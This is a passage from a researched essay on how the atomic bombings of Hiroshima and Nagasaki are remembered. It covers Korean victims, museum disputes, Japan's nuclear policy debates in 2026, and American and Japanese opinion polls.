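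People used the phrase "the only A-bombed nation" as an argument as well as a description. In 2007 the defence minister, Fumio Kyuma, said that the bombing of Nagasaki had ended the war and "could not have been helped". Politicians and newspapers across the political spectrum answered that no minister of the only A-bombed nation could say such a thing, and Kyuma resigned. Emperor Hirohito had said much the same about Hiroshima in 1975, and survivors sent him letters of protest.

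The phrase is inaccurate if it means that only Japanese people suffered, since many of the victims were Korean. Kwon rejects ignorance as an explanation for its use, because the phrase became more popular after the Korean survivors became well known. He concludes that it was a way to restore a Japanese identity as victims, first against the Koreans' claims and later against North Korea's nuclear programme.

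His point about ignorance is convincing, but the rest of the explanation has weaker support. In his sample of anti-nuclear declarations by local governments, the phrase appears in 51 percent of those from the 1980s, 50 percent from the 1990s and 57 percent from the 2000s. The share rose only slightly, so much of the growth in its use in the 1980s probably came from the large number of declarations. In the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, the phrase peaked in 1995, the fiftieth anniversary, and then declined, although North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006. Hiroshima used the phrase in only ten of its 68 annual peace declarations up to 2015.

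### Who benefited from the memory

Historians disagree about who was most responsible for making victimhood so central. *Living With the Bomb*, another article in *The Asia-Pacific Journal*, argues that the Japanese state encouraged it to draw attention away from its own crimes. Orr at first suspected something similar but changed his mind. He found that proud conservatives such as Yasuhiro Nakasone, who later became prime minister, did not like to think of themselves as victims, and that the emphasis on suffering was more typical of liberals who regarded war itself as evil. He also found that Japanese accounts often recognised the suffering of other Asians. The Japan Times' reviewer thinks this is too charitable, because conservative politicians had an obvious interest in presenting themselves as victims of the militarists.

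The events of 1954 support Orr, since the government defended the tests while fishmongers and women's groups organised against them. The reviewer's argument fits the occupation years better, when blaming a few generals protected many other people. Conservatives also learned to use the peace movement's language. By the early 1970s the Liberal Democrats had adopted three principles, under which Japan would not make, possess or admit nuclear weapons, and had sent a prime minister to the Hiroshima ceremony for the first time. According to Zwigenberg, they were secretly helping the Americans break those principles.

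Zwigenberg argues that the way people commemorated Hiroshima made its memory harmless, so nobody needed to suppress it. They treated the bomb as a terrible mistake that had interrupted human progress, and the city's sacrifice as what put progress back on course. Few of them asked whether progress had produced the bomb. Nakasone, who had seen the cloud over Hiroshima, wrote that the sight inspired him to promote nuclear power, without which Japan would always be a "fourth-rate nation". Even survivors' organisations supported using atomic energy "for life rather than death". Zwigenberg also finds that the United States almost vanished from discussions in Hiroshima from about 1970.

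This description fits the park better than the movement. A campaign in which a third of Japan signed a protest against weapons tests by the United States, its ally, was not harmless to either government. But Zwigenberg's account of the memory is persuasive for the period after the movement split and Japan grew rich.

He also argues that Hiroshima helped shape how the rest of the world remembers atrocities. The American psychiatrist Robert Lifton visited the museum in 1962, was so shaken that he stayed to work with survivors, and went on to change how psychiatrists understand trauma. *Never Again* (Zwigenberg, 2015) is about a peace march that set out from Hiroshima for Auschwitz the same year. The marchers and an organisation of Auschwitz survivors exchanged testimonies and relics, including victims' ashes. In both Japan and Israel, ordinary survivors gained public authority by testifying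 before large audiences, in Japan at the 1955 conference in Hiroshima and in Israel at the 1961 trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Israel's leaders nevertheless drew almost the opposite lesson from the Holocaust. David Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister, wanted an atomic bomb to prevent another one.

### Nagasaki's Catholic interpretation

Nagasaki has the same kind of park, ceremony and declaration as Hiroshima, but remembrance there began differently. The second bomb exploded over Urakami, a northern district home to Japan's largest Catholic community, and killed about 8,500 of its roughly 12,000 parishioners. Many were descendants of Christians who had practised their faith in secret through more than two centuries of persecution.

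Their best-known spokesman was Takashi Nagai, a radiologist and Catholic convert whose wife died in the bombing. Nagai spoke at a requiem Mass beside the ruined cathedral in November 1945. Cloud over another city had brought the bomber to Nagasaki, and he told the mourners that this was no accident. He said God had chosen Urakami as a pure lamb to be burned on the altar in atonement for the sins of the war. He observed that the cathedral had caught fire around the hour the emperor decided on peace, and he asked the survivors to give thanks. Nagai printed the address in *The Bells of Nagasaki*, which became a bestseller in 1949. The occupation authorities allowed the book to appear only with an appendix on Japanese atrocities in Manila. By then Nagai was dying of leukaemia, and Hirohito visited him that year.

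The address gave meaning to deaths that some neighbours were calling a punishment for following a foreign religion. Like the emperor's broadcast, it presented the suffering of the innocent as leading to peace. The philosopher Shinji Takahashi later objected that if the bombing was God's will, neither those who started the war nor those who dropped the bomb had to answer for it. Some Catholic survivors felt freer to disagree with Nagai after Pope John Paul II said in Hiroshima in 1981 that war was "the work of man".

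Japanese people sometimes contrast the two cities by saying that Hiroshima rages while Nagasaki prays. Nagai's influence is one source of the saying, and Nagasaki's treatment of its ruins may be another. The city pulled down most of what remained of the cathedral in 1958 so that parishioners could build a new one, and it has no landmark as famous as Hiroshima's dome.

### The last of the survivors

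The contrast did not hold in August 2026. In the City of Hiroshima's *Peace Declaration* (2026), Mayor Kazumi Matsui condemned nuclear threats and "imperious actions by major powers", but did not mention which country had bombed his city. Nagasaki's mayor, Shiro Suzuki, began the City of Nagasaki's *Nagasaki Peace Declaration* with a bomb dropped "by a U.S. Army Air Forces bomber". He also called nuclear weapons an "absolute evil" and rejected the claim that they are a necessary evil.

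Both mayors attacked the theory of nuclear deterrence, and both partly blamed the Japanese government. Japan relies on the nuclear umbrella, the American promise to defend it with nuclear weapons, and has not joined the 2017 treaty that bans such weapons. Matsui asked the government to attend the treaty's first review conference that November as an observer and then to ratify the treaty. Suzuki wanted a security policy without nuclear weapons, and reminded the government of its duty as "the only country to have suffered atomic bombings in war". About 50,000 people attended the Hiroshima ceremony, according to Jiji Press' *Hiroshima Mayor Urges World Leaders to Work for Nuclear Abolition* (2026). Euronews reported that survivors there were worried about growing support for nuclear deterrence, even in Japan.

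Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize for reminding people of the horror of nuclear weapons and strengthening the taboo against their use (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Japanese A-Bomb Survivors Group Wins Nobel Peace Prize*). But by the end of March 2026, only 91,105 recognised survivors were still alive, down from a peak of 372,264 in 1981, and their average age was 86.66 (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). *Aging atomic bomb survivors in Japan weigh the future of peace movement*, the source of these figures, also reports that Hidankyo's member groups in 13 of Japan's 47 prefectures have disbanded.

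Hidankyo has been discussing its future for about ten years. At its general meeting in June 2026, it gave itself one more year to choose between closing down and handing over to the survivors' children and other supporters. The children already lead the groups in five prefectures, but the second-generation organisations that work with Hidankyo have only 1,999 members in total. Michiko Kodama, Hidankyo's 88-year-old assistant secretary general, said at its seventieth anniversary that she would keep passing down the stories for as long as she lived, according to Adnkronos' *Hidankyo calls for nuclear free world on 70th anniv* (2026).

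## What does the Japanese account leave out, and who contests it?

Whoever carries on the survivors' message will also inherit an old argument about it. Critics in Korea, China and Japan itself say that it leaves out the war Japan had been waging in Asia and the Koreans who died in the bombings. Others point out that Japan's leaders mourn the victims every August while depending on American nuclear weapons. Japanese nationalists complain that the official account hardly blames the United States.

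### The Korean victims

Japan had ruled Korea since 1910, and by 1945 about two million Koreans were living in Japan. Many had left poor farming districts to look for work. So many of Hiroshima's Koreans came from one of these districts, Hapcheon, that people call it "Korea's Hiroshima". The wartime government had conscripted other Koreans as soldiers or labourers, some for Mitsubishi's plants in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

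Nobody knows how many Koreans the bombs killed. The Korean survivors' association, founded in 1967, estimates that 70,000 were in the two cities and that 40,000 of them died. Scientists who re-estimated the total death toll in the 1970s put the Korean dead at 5,000 to 8,000 in Hiroshima and 1,500 to 2,000 in Nagasaki. These estimates differ by a factor of at least four, compared with about two for estimates of all victims. Wartime records of Korean workers and their families were especially poor. Even by the low estimate, Koreans were by far the largest group of victims who were not ethnically Japanese.

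Most of the Korean survivors went home after the war, to a country where doctors knew little about radiation sickness. Those who stayed in Japan had trouble getting the peace movement's attention. Kwon found that a Korean resident complained in July 1955, at a meeting to prepare for the first world conference, that the organisers had turned down information about Korean survivors because "there were no family registration records". He found no sign that any anti-nuclear organisation acted on such appeals. Japanese writers began to pay attention only after survivors in South Korea started to organise in the 1960s.

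The 1957 law on medical care did not exclude foreigners, but officials applied it only to people living in Japan. In 1970 a Korean survivor, Son Jin-doo, entered Japan illegally to get treatment. The police arrested him, and he sued for the certificate that entitles survivors to free care. Japan's Supreme Court ruled for him in 1978, partly because it saw the law as a form of state compensation for harm caused by the war. Japanese survivors had been making the same argument to their government for twenty years.

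By then the health ministry had found another way to limit the cost. From 1974 survivors lost their allowances when they left Japan, which excluded almost all survivors in Korea. The ministry dropped this rule in 2003 after losing another case. By 2015, when the Supreme Court held that survivors abroad were entitled to have their medical costs paid in full, most of the people who might have benefited were dead.

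In 1970, Korean residents put up a monument to their dead in Hiroshima, across the river from the Peace Memorial Park because the city was allowing no new monuments inside. They chose the spot because rescuers had found Yi U, a Korean prince serving in the Japanese army, near it on the day of the bombing. But many visitors saw the monument's exclusion from the park as one more case of discrimination against Koreans, this time after death. Organisations loyal to South and North Korea also disagreed about whether to build a joint memorial, which delayed a solution. The city let the monument into the park in 1999. In 2023, the leaders of Japan and South Korea paid their respects there together for the first time.

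The phrase "the only A-bombed nation" makes these victims easy to forget. Japan is the only country that has been attacked with nuclear weapons, but people who use the phrase easily slip from talking about the country to talking about its people. In 1989 the city of Hirakata, near Osaka, removed the words "the only A-bombed people in the world" from its anti-nuclear declaration because Koreans and Chinese had also been victims. Kwon calls this case extremely rare. He also finds "the only A-bombed nation" in just one of the 17 local declarations from Hiroshima Prefecture, compared with about half of those nationwide. Eight of the 17 instead use "the first A-bombed prefecture", which covers everyone who was there.

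### The bombs as liberation

Japanese rule in Korea ended the day Japan announced its surrender, and most South Koreans learned that the bombs had caused this. In August 1959 the *Chosun Ilbo*, a conservative newspaper, printed a photograph of ruined Hiroshima with a caption calling 6 August the day when "a monster called militarism took its last breath". Kwon describes this as the American necessity account with a different benefit, in which the bombs brought an early end to colonial rule rather than to the war.

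Koreans who hold this view often find Japanese mourning for Hiroshima self-serving. In 1995 the journalist Choi Jung-ho asked why Germans kept quiet about the Allied firebombing of Dresden when the Japanese talked so much about Hiroshima. He answered that the Japanese "have forgotten 1931 and 1941, and only remember 1945". Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

China's objection is similar. When UNESCO considered Hiroshima's dome for its World Heritage list in 1996, China abstained. Its delegates said that other Asian peoples had suffered the greatest losses in the war, and that the few people who denied this might exploit the listing. For most Chinese people, the war began in 1937 or 1931, and the bombings came at its end.

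The estimate of lives saved given earlier gives this view some support, since most of the people who would have died in a longer war lived in occupied Asia. But the view depends on the bombs having ended the war, which historians dispute. If Hasegawa is right about the Soviet attack, Koreans owed their liberation at least as much to the Soviet army, which then occupied the northern half of their country. The view also leaves out the Koreans who died in Hiroshima nine days before Korea was liberated.

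Kwon thinks this leaves South Koreans who oppose all nuclear weapons with an awkward choice. They can treat the bombs of 1945 as an exception or deny that the bombs brought liberation. Otherwise, they seem to wish colonial rule had lasted longer. The choice is less stark than he makes it, because a person can believe the bombings shortened the occupation of Korea and still think it was wrong to kill a city's civilians for that purpose.

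### What museums say about the war

Japanese critics have mostly fought over museums. Hiroshima was a military city long before it became known for peace. The emperor directed the war against China from there in 1894 and 1895, and the hall that became the Atomic Bomb Dome promoted the products of an expanding empire. In 1987 citizens' groups asked the city to add a section on Japanese aggression to its museum, but the city refused after an association of bereaved military families objected. A new building that opened in 1994 covered the city's military past. In nearby Kure, a museum about the battleship *Yamato* drew 1.7 million visitors in its first year, more than the 1.31 million who visited Hiroshima's museum in 2014.

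Osaka's peace museum went in the opposite direction. It opened in 1991 with displays on the Japanese army's conduct in China, Korea and South-East Asia. Politicians from the Osaka Restoration Association, a local conservative party, called such displays "masochistic", and the party's leaders threatened to close the museum. When it reopened in April 2015 after a renovation, it concentrated on the American air raids on Osaka, and most of the material on Japanese aggression was gone. Supporters of the change thought a local museum should teach children what had happened to their own city, but children who learn only about the raids will not learn why the Americans bombed the city. American veterans had made much the same complaint about the Smithsonian's first script.

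The current dispute is in Nagasaki, where the city is replacing much of its museum's exhibition for the first time since 1996. In the museum's timeline of the war, the entry for December 1937 reads "Nanjing was occupied; a massacre occurred". The new text uses the name "Nanjing Incident" instead, though it still mentions the killing of many civilians and captured soldiers. The international tribunal that tried Japan's leaders after the war put the number of dead at over 200,000.

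The fullest history of the dispute comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has its own interest in the subject. According to *How "Nanjing Massacre" was distorted into "Nanjing Incident" at Nagasaki A-bomb museum* (2026), the museum originally planned to show photographs of the massacre, the army's germ warfare unit and the women the army forced into prostitution. Before the opening in 1996, conservative politicians got the city to replace a massacre photograph with one of Japanese troops entering Nanjing. Progressive groups protested, and the museum substituted a film still of soldiers driving residents along. Nationalists then surrounded the city hall and the museum with more than a hundred sound trucks, and one group sued. Its leader, Masamitsu Watanabe, asked the museum in 2020 to revise its references to the massacre and now sits on the museum's advisory council.

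One writer made the strict nationalist case in a public comment that the city published on its website. The writer asserted that there was no evidence for the killings at Nanjing, that the story was Chinese or American propaganda, and that the museum must stop teaching false history to students and foreigners. The first claim is wrong, and even Japan's Foreign Ministry accepts that the army killed civilians there. The city did not adopt that claim. Officials said they were following government-approved textbooks and the Foreign Ministry's wording.

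Their explanation is better than their critics allow. "Nanjing Incident" is a common term in Japanese, and historians who have documented the atrocities use it too. Tokushi Kasahara, one of the best known, made it the title of his 1997 book. Other parts of the new text are blunter than the old one. *Japan museum under fire for ‘rewriting history’ with Nanking ‘incident’ label* (Ryall, 2026) reports that the new text calls the attack on China an "invasion". According to a Chinese newspaper article, *日本长崎企图修改南京大屠杀表述* (严, 2026), the old text described the Japanese army in Manchuria as trying to "expand its power", whereas the draft described it as pressing on with its "aggression" in northern China. One council member complained that the new wording was subjective and lacked neutrality.

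Losing the timeline may matter more than losing the word. The city plans to remove the whole display, titled "The Sino-Japanese War and the Pacific War". The final design, 長崎市's *長崎原爆資料館展示更新実施設計* (2026), replaces it with a section titled "Two World Wars", which makes Japan's invasion of China one part of a much larger story. One entry on the old timeline recorded that naval aircraft took off from Omura, near Nagasaki, to bomb Nanjing in August 1937. Noboru Sakiyama, who chairs a small private museum in the city about Japanese aggression, doubts that separate panels can convey how one event led to another. He also regrets that a lounge will replace an area where visitors can watch films of the war.

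Defenders of the old exhibition have a practical argument as well as a moral one. Iccho Itoh, a former mayor, said that Nagasaki's appeals for abolition would never reach the world "without our own reflection". Tatsuo Sekiguchi, who leads a citizens' group, gave some evidence for this in 央视新闻's *日本长崎篡改“南京大屠杀”展陈表述引发不满* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. He said that when a survivors' group put testimonies online with English subtitles, some commenters told Japan not to forget Nanjing. Xinhua's *Nagasaki A-bomb museum begins replacing "Nanjing Massacre" with "Nanjing Incident"* (2026) reports that several members of the museum's council had the same worry. The city went ahead with the changes anyway and expects to finish them by mid-March 2027.

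Museums also have to decide how much of the bombing children should see. In 2017 Hiroshima's museum removed its plastic figures of burned people with skin hanging from their arms because it wanted to rely on real belongings and photographs. Generations of schoolchildren remembered being terrified by these figures, or by the wax ones they replaced in 1991. Some visitors feared that the exhibit would be too gentle without them, while some survivors had always thought the figures were less horrible than what they had seen.

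In 2012 the school board in Matsue, a city in western Japan, told schools to restrict access to *Barefoot Gen*, a comic by the Hiroshima survivor Keiji Nakazawa. The scenes that troubled the board most showed Japanese soldiers committing atrocities in Asia, so the dispute may have been about politics as well as what frightens children. The board reversed its decision the next year after public protests.

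### Survivors and mayors who blamed Japan

Nakazawa is one of many survivors who remember more than Japan's own pain. In his comic he attacks the emperor and the militarists as well as the United States, and one of the most sympathetic characters is a Korean neighbour. The poet Sadako Kurihara, who survived the Hiroshima bombing, wrote in 1972 that when the Japanese say "Hiroshima", others answer with Pearl Harbor and Nanjing. She thought Japan would have to deal with its own guilt before anyone would listen with sympathy. Kwon quotes a later poem in which she attacks the national flag that flies beside the cenotaph, because soldiers had died for that flag and for the emperor.

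Takashi Hiraoka, who had written about Korean survivors as a journalist in the 1960s, became mayor of Hiroshima in 1991. In his first peace declaration, he apologised for the suffering that Japan's colonial rule and war had inflicted on Asia and the Pacific.

Hitoshi Motoshima was mayor of Nagasaki from 1979 to 1995. In December 1988, while Emperor Hirohito was dying, Motoshima told the city assembly that he thought the emperor bore some responsibility for the war. Conservatives demanded that he take it back, and he refused. In January 1990 a right-wing extremist shot him for the remark. Motoshima survived, and the voters re-elected him the following year.

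After leaving office, Motoshima criticised Hiroshima in a 1997 essay whose title means roughly "Hiroshima, do not be arrogant". Responding to the dome's World Heritage listing, he argued that the bombings were a consequence of Japanese aggression, and that Hiroshima had sought the world's recognition without first facing what Japan had done to its neighbours. As a Catholic and former mayor of Nagasaki, he could say this more freely than most people, though many survivors found it hurtful.

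Motoshima was right that the bombings had a history, but his argument is much weaker if it means the victims deserved them. Kwon, who is critical of Japanese victimhood, asks why ordinary people in the two cities should have had to suffer for the war, and whether supporting it from home was enough to make them guilty. Many of the dead were children, and some were Korean conscripts who had no say in the war. Motoshima's argument can also excuse the people who chose to bomb a city, a criticism Takahashi made of Nagai's idea that the bombing was God's will.

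Nationalists object to this willingness to blame Japan. In 1970 the group that wanted to replace the cenotaph's inscription wrote that the existing words erased an atrocity "unforgiveable by international law". In 1996 Shizuka Kamei, a Liberal Democratic member of parliament, visited the park and called the cenotaph disturbing because Japan had not dropped the bomb. These critics are easy to dismiss because they usually ignore or deny Japan's own crimes. But they are right that public commemoration in Hiroshima has seldom held the United States responsible. Kwon agrees, but attributes the omission to the wish to avoid discussing Japan's own war.

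### Living under the umbrella

The charge that Japan does not mean what it says about nuclear weapons also stems from its relations with Washington. Fumio Kyuma, who represented a Nagasaki constituency, resigned as defence minister in 2007, three days after saying that the bombing of Nagasaki "could not have been helped". He had acknowledged to his university audience that countless people there suffered terribly, but he also thought the bomb had prevented a Soviet occupation of northern Japan.

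Kwon points out that Kyuma had only said what Japan's postwar policy implied. Japan grew rich under American protection, and no postwar government has officially protested against the bombings, though the wartime government did so through Switzerland on 10 August 1945. Kyuma's critics could reply that accepting an ally's protection does not require approving of everything the ally has done. Still, almost none of the politicians who condemned him proposed giving up the American nuclear umbrella.

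Japan's absence from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons raises the same difficulty. The treaty has 75 member states, and its first review conference ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. In August, Hiroshima's Mayor Matsui had asked the government to attend as an observer, which would not have bound Japan to anything. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi announced on 24 November that Japan would not attend, saying that the treaty did not fit its policy of nuclear deterrence and that attending "would send the wrong message". Matsui called this "clearly contrary to the wishes" of the survivors, according to *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026).

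The government argues that Japan's neighbours China, Russia and North Korea all have nuclear weapons and have not joined the treaty. News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer* reports that Motegi also argued that a world without nuclear weapons would need the cooperation of the countries that have them. These are serious reasons not to join the treaty, but they are less persuasive as reasons not to observe its meetings. Germany and Norway, which also rely on American nuclear weapons, sent observers in 2022 and 2023, although both stayed away in 2025.

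Asagiri (2026), in *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review as Its Non-Nuclear Principles Come Under Scrutiny*, notes that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the older forum that does include the main nuclear powers, failed in May for the third time in a row.

Survivors and local leaders went to New York without their government. Nagasaki's mayor and Hiroshima's governor spoke. *Hidankyo Official Urges Action for Nuke Abolition* (2026) reports that Jiro Hamasumi, Hidankyo's secretary general, told the conference that the nuclear powers' behaviour was "absolutely unacceptable" and referred to the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war.

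### The third principle

In 2026 the Japanese government began to reconsider one of the three non-nuclear principles. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's cabinet proposed the principles in 1967, and parliament confirmed them in 1971, as policy rather than law. The third bars anyone from bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, but governments did not always keep to it. Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a hostile column for Xinhua, recalls that a Foreign Ministry panel confirmed a secret Cold War agreement that let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports.

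Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has disliked the third principle for years. In an article reprinted by nuclear-news as *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026), the journalist Takahashi Kosuke writes that she objected in 2022, when she was a cabinet minister, to a sentence in the National Security Strategy promising that the principles would not change. Her government plans to revise that document and two others by the end of 2026.

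In June the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in her coalition, called for a "realistic review" of the third principle. The party grew out of the Osaka movement that had fought over the peace museum. Someone in the party told the *Mainichi Shimbun* that the prime minister's office had asked it to "go a step further" because the Liberal Democrats could not bring themselves to say certain things. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), which relays the newspaper's report, also gives the military argument for a review. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines and expects to deploy it after 2032. Vessels carrying it might need to use American bases in Japan, and supporters of a review think that turning them away would weaken the deterrent that protects Japan.

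On 17 July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that Japan should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo". Satoshi Tanaka, who speaks for the survivors' organisations in Hiroshima, called his remarks "utterly unforgivable". In Xinhua's *A-bomb survivors' groups in Japan's Hiroshima criticize DM's nuclear-related remarks* (2026), Tanaka says that survivors and the government have never been so far apart. Koizumi kept his job, unlike Kyuma. Kyuma had excused the bombing of Nagasaki, while Koizumi had called for a debate, but even such a call would once have been much harder for a minister to make.

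Takaichi was more careful when she spoke at the Hiroshima ceremony on 6 August. She said Japan upholds the three principles, without promising that it would go on doing so. One opposition leader, Junya Ogawa, complained that she had described the policy without committing to it, while another, Yuichiro Tamaki, found nothing new in her statement. A source close to Takaichi told the *Mainichi* that the wording was deliberate, according to Xinhua's *Japanese PM's remarks on non-nuclear principles in Hiroshima criticized as ambiguous* (2026). Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that in October she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about how the new documents would describe the principles.

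By November the government was leaning towards keeping the principles and adding an exception for emergencies. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to Katsuya Okada, foreign minister in a centre-left government in 2010. Okada had told parliament that if Japan could not be safe without a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide, stake its future on the decision and explain it to the public. A written exception would go further than Okada's statement, although Takaichi's supporters can say that it only records what a previous government had already admitted. Okada was describing a desperate choice that a government might face. A written exception would let officials plan for such visits in advance, and it would be much easier to widen later.

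The government is also considering whether to delete a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reports that even some in the ruling party fear this would suggest Japan no longer takes the principles seriously. Shigemitsu Tanaka, a co-chair of Hidankyo who helped accept its Nobel Prize, told the Global Times in *Easing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles would send a dangerous signal* (2026) that any dilution of the principles was "absolutely unacceptable". The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and China has nuclear weapons. Tanaka and other survivors believe Japan owes it to the dead at least to keep nuclear weapons out of the country, while the government sees the US nuclear umbrella as the way to prevent another Hiroshima.

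## What do Americans and Japanese believe today?

In polls, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings in August 1945, and 35 percent called them justified in June 2025. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the change because the polls offered different answer choices. Most Japanese people have long thought the bombings were wrong, though far fewer call them unforgivable.

### American opinion since 1945

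Gallup's first question was "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Gallup (2005) dates the interviews to 10–15 August, but elsewhere Gallup places them about two weeks after the attacks, when Japan had already announced its surrender. On either date, Americans were judging a weapon used on an enemy they were still fighting or had just beaten.

That September the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago asked people what they would have done themselves. Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015) reports that 44 percent would have bombed one city at a time, and 23 percent would have wiped out cities in general. Another 26 percent would have bombed a place with no people, and 4 percent would not have used the bomb at all.

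Gallup returned to the subject in 1990, asking whether, "looking back", people approved of "using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities in 1945". Pew kept most of that wording but asked whether using the bomb was "justified" or "not justified". Other pollsters asked whether it was right, or a good decision. *70 Years after the Atomic Bombs*, by a professor at a Tokyo university, compares many of these surveys (Nishioka, 2015). The table adds polls by Quinnipiac University (from CBS News' *Poll*), Rasmussen Reports (from *58% Say Bombing Hiroshima, Nagasaki Was Good Decision*, 2012) and CBS (reported by The Daily Wire, a conservative site), as well as Pew's latest. The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

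| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Yes (%) | No (%) | No opinion (%) | Yes, among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Gallup, face to face | Approve? | 85 | 10 | 5 | 89 |
| July 1990 and November 1991 | Gallup, telephone | Approve? | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56 |
| December 1994 | Gallup, telephone | Approve? | 55 | 39 | 6 | 59 |
| July 1995 | Gallup, telephone | Approve? | 59 | 35 | 6 | 63 |
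| July 2005 | Gallup, 1,010 by telephone | Approve? | 57 | 38 | 5 | 60 |
| 2005 | Associated Press | Approve? (four degrees) | 47 | 45 | 7 | 51 |
| August 2009 | Quinnipiac, over 2,400 voters | Right thing to do? | 61 | 22 | 16 | 73 |
| August 2012 | Rasmussen, 1,000 by telephone | Good decision? | 58 | 19 | 23 | 75 |
| February 2015 | Pew, 1,000 by telephone | Justified? | 56 | 34 | 10 | 62 |
| July 2015 | YouGov, online | Right decision? | 46 | 29 | 26 | 61 |
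| 2016 | CBS | Approve? | 43 | 43 | 14 | 50 |
| June 2025 | Pew, 2,514, mostly online | Justified? | 35 | 31 | 33 | 53 |

Most of the fall from 85 percent came before 1990. During that period, the pollster Harris asked whether the United States had been right to drop the bombs to save American lives, and 70 percent agreed in 1965 and 63 percent in 1982. From 1990, Gallup's figures barely moved for fifteen years. The Smithsonian cancelled its exhibit between the December 1994 and July 1995 polls, and approval rose by only four points, which could be chance.

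Gallup also asked whether the bombs had saved lives, the claim behind the necessity account. In 2005, 80 percent of Americans thought the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, down from 86 percent in 1995. Only 41 percent thought the bombs had saved more Japanese lives than they took, while 47 percent thought the opposite. Since 57 percent approved of the bombings, at least 23 percent of Americans must have believed that the bombs saved American lives without approving of their use.

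In 1995, 59 percent of Americans approved of Truman's decision, but when Gallup asked what they would have done in his place, only 44 percent said they would have ordered the bombings. Half said they would have tried some other way to make Japan surrender.

### What the "not sure" answer changes

Support for the bombings was 21 points lower in Pew's 2025 survey than in its 2015 survey, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that it "fell sharply". Part of the drop may come from a change in how Pew asked the question. In 2015, interviewers offered only two answers over the telephone, and people without a view had to volunteer that they didn't know. In 2025, most people answered online, where "not sure" was one of the choices (Pew Research Center, 2025). The share without an opinion rose from 10 to about 33 percent. Some of these people would probably have picked a side if an interviewer had been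 waiting for an answer.

YouGov's poll of July 2015 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It found 46 percent in favour, ten points fewer than Pew had found five months earlier, but 26 percent had no opinion. Among those who did, support was almost the same in both polls, at 61 percent in YouGov's and 62 percent in Pew's. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53 percent of people with an opinion were in favour, so support within this group fell by about nine points between 2015 and 2025.

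This assumes that the people who were unsure would have split the same way as everyone else, which nobody knows. But the "not sure" option is unlikely to explain the whole change. Suppose opinion had not changed since 2015 and 10 percent would still have declined to choose if "not sure" had not been offered. About 24 percent of the 2025 sample would then have had to pick a side, and seven out of eight of them would have had to say "justified" to reproduce the 2015 result.

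Some of the fall since 2015 is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Between 2005 and 2016, approval among people with an opinion ranged from 50 to 75 percent depending on the pollster, a much wider range than nine points. Combining different pollsters' results into one series can easily mislead. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, describes approval falling from 85 percent in 1945 to 57 in 2005 and 46 in 2015. It warns that the figures depend on wording, but the 2015 figure comes from YouGov, which had many undecided respondents.

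Support for the bombings had already fallen below a majority before Pew's latest survey. When YouGov (2020) asked 6,313 adults whether the decision was right or wrong, no answer got more than 39 percent. Opposition has not grown as support has fallen. Pew found that 34 percent called the bombings unjustified in 2015 and 31 percent did in 2025.

### Who approves

Men, older people and Republicans have viewed the bombings more favourably in each of these surveys that reported the groups separately. The 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025).

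| Group | Gallup 2005, approve (%) | Pew 2015, justified (%) | Pew 2025, justified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 73 | 62 | 51 |
| Women | 42 | 50 | 20 |
| Under 30 | 56 | 47 | 27 |
| 65 and over | 61 | 70 | 48 |
| Republicans | 73 | 74 | 51 |
| Democrats | 47 | 52 | 23 |

The difference between men and women is the most striking. Part of the drop among women since 2015 must come from the new "not sure" answer, which 43 percent of women chose in 2025, compared with 22 percent of men. But women who took a side were much more critical than men, and 36 percent of all women called the bombings unjustified. Party doesn't explain the difference. In Gallup's 2005 poll, Democratic men were slightly more likely to approve than Republican women, by 63 percent to 60.

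Republicans are divided among themselves. In 2025, 61 percent of conservative Republicans called the bombings justified and 14 percent called them unjustified. Among moderate and liberal Republicans, 35 percent called them justified and 31 percent unjustified. Half of liberal Democrats called them unjustified.

Among adults under 30, 44 percent said the bombings were not justified and 27 percent said they were. Support will not necessarily disappear as older Americans die, however. In Gallup's 1995 poll, 80 percent of people over 65, the wartime generation, approved of the bombings, compared with 46 percent of those under 30. But by 2005 the figure for under-30s had risen to 56 percent. Nishioka also points out that more than 40 percent of the generation aged 45 to 64 in 2015 had disapproved twenty years earlier. In 2015, only 21 percent of that age group told YouGov that the decision was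 wrong. YouGov's undecided option lowered that number, but some people may also have changed their minds as they grew older.

### Japanese opinion

Japanese polls have the same problem with wording. In 1995 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, asked whether dropping the bombs had been the right choice for the United States at the time. In Japan, 8 percent said yes and 58 percent said no. NHK also asked the question in other countries. About 60 percent said yes in the United States and in South Korea, where many people associate the bombs with liberation. In Germany, 4 percent said yes.

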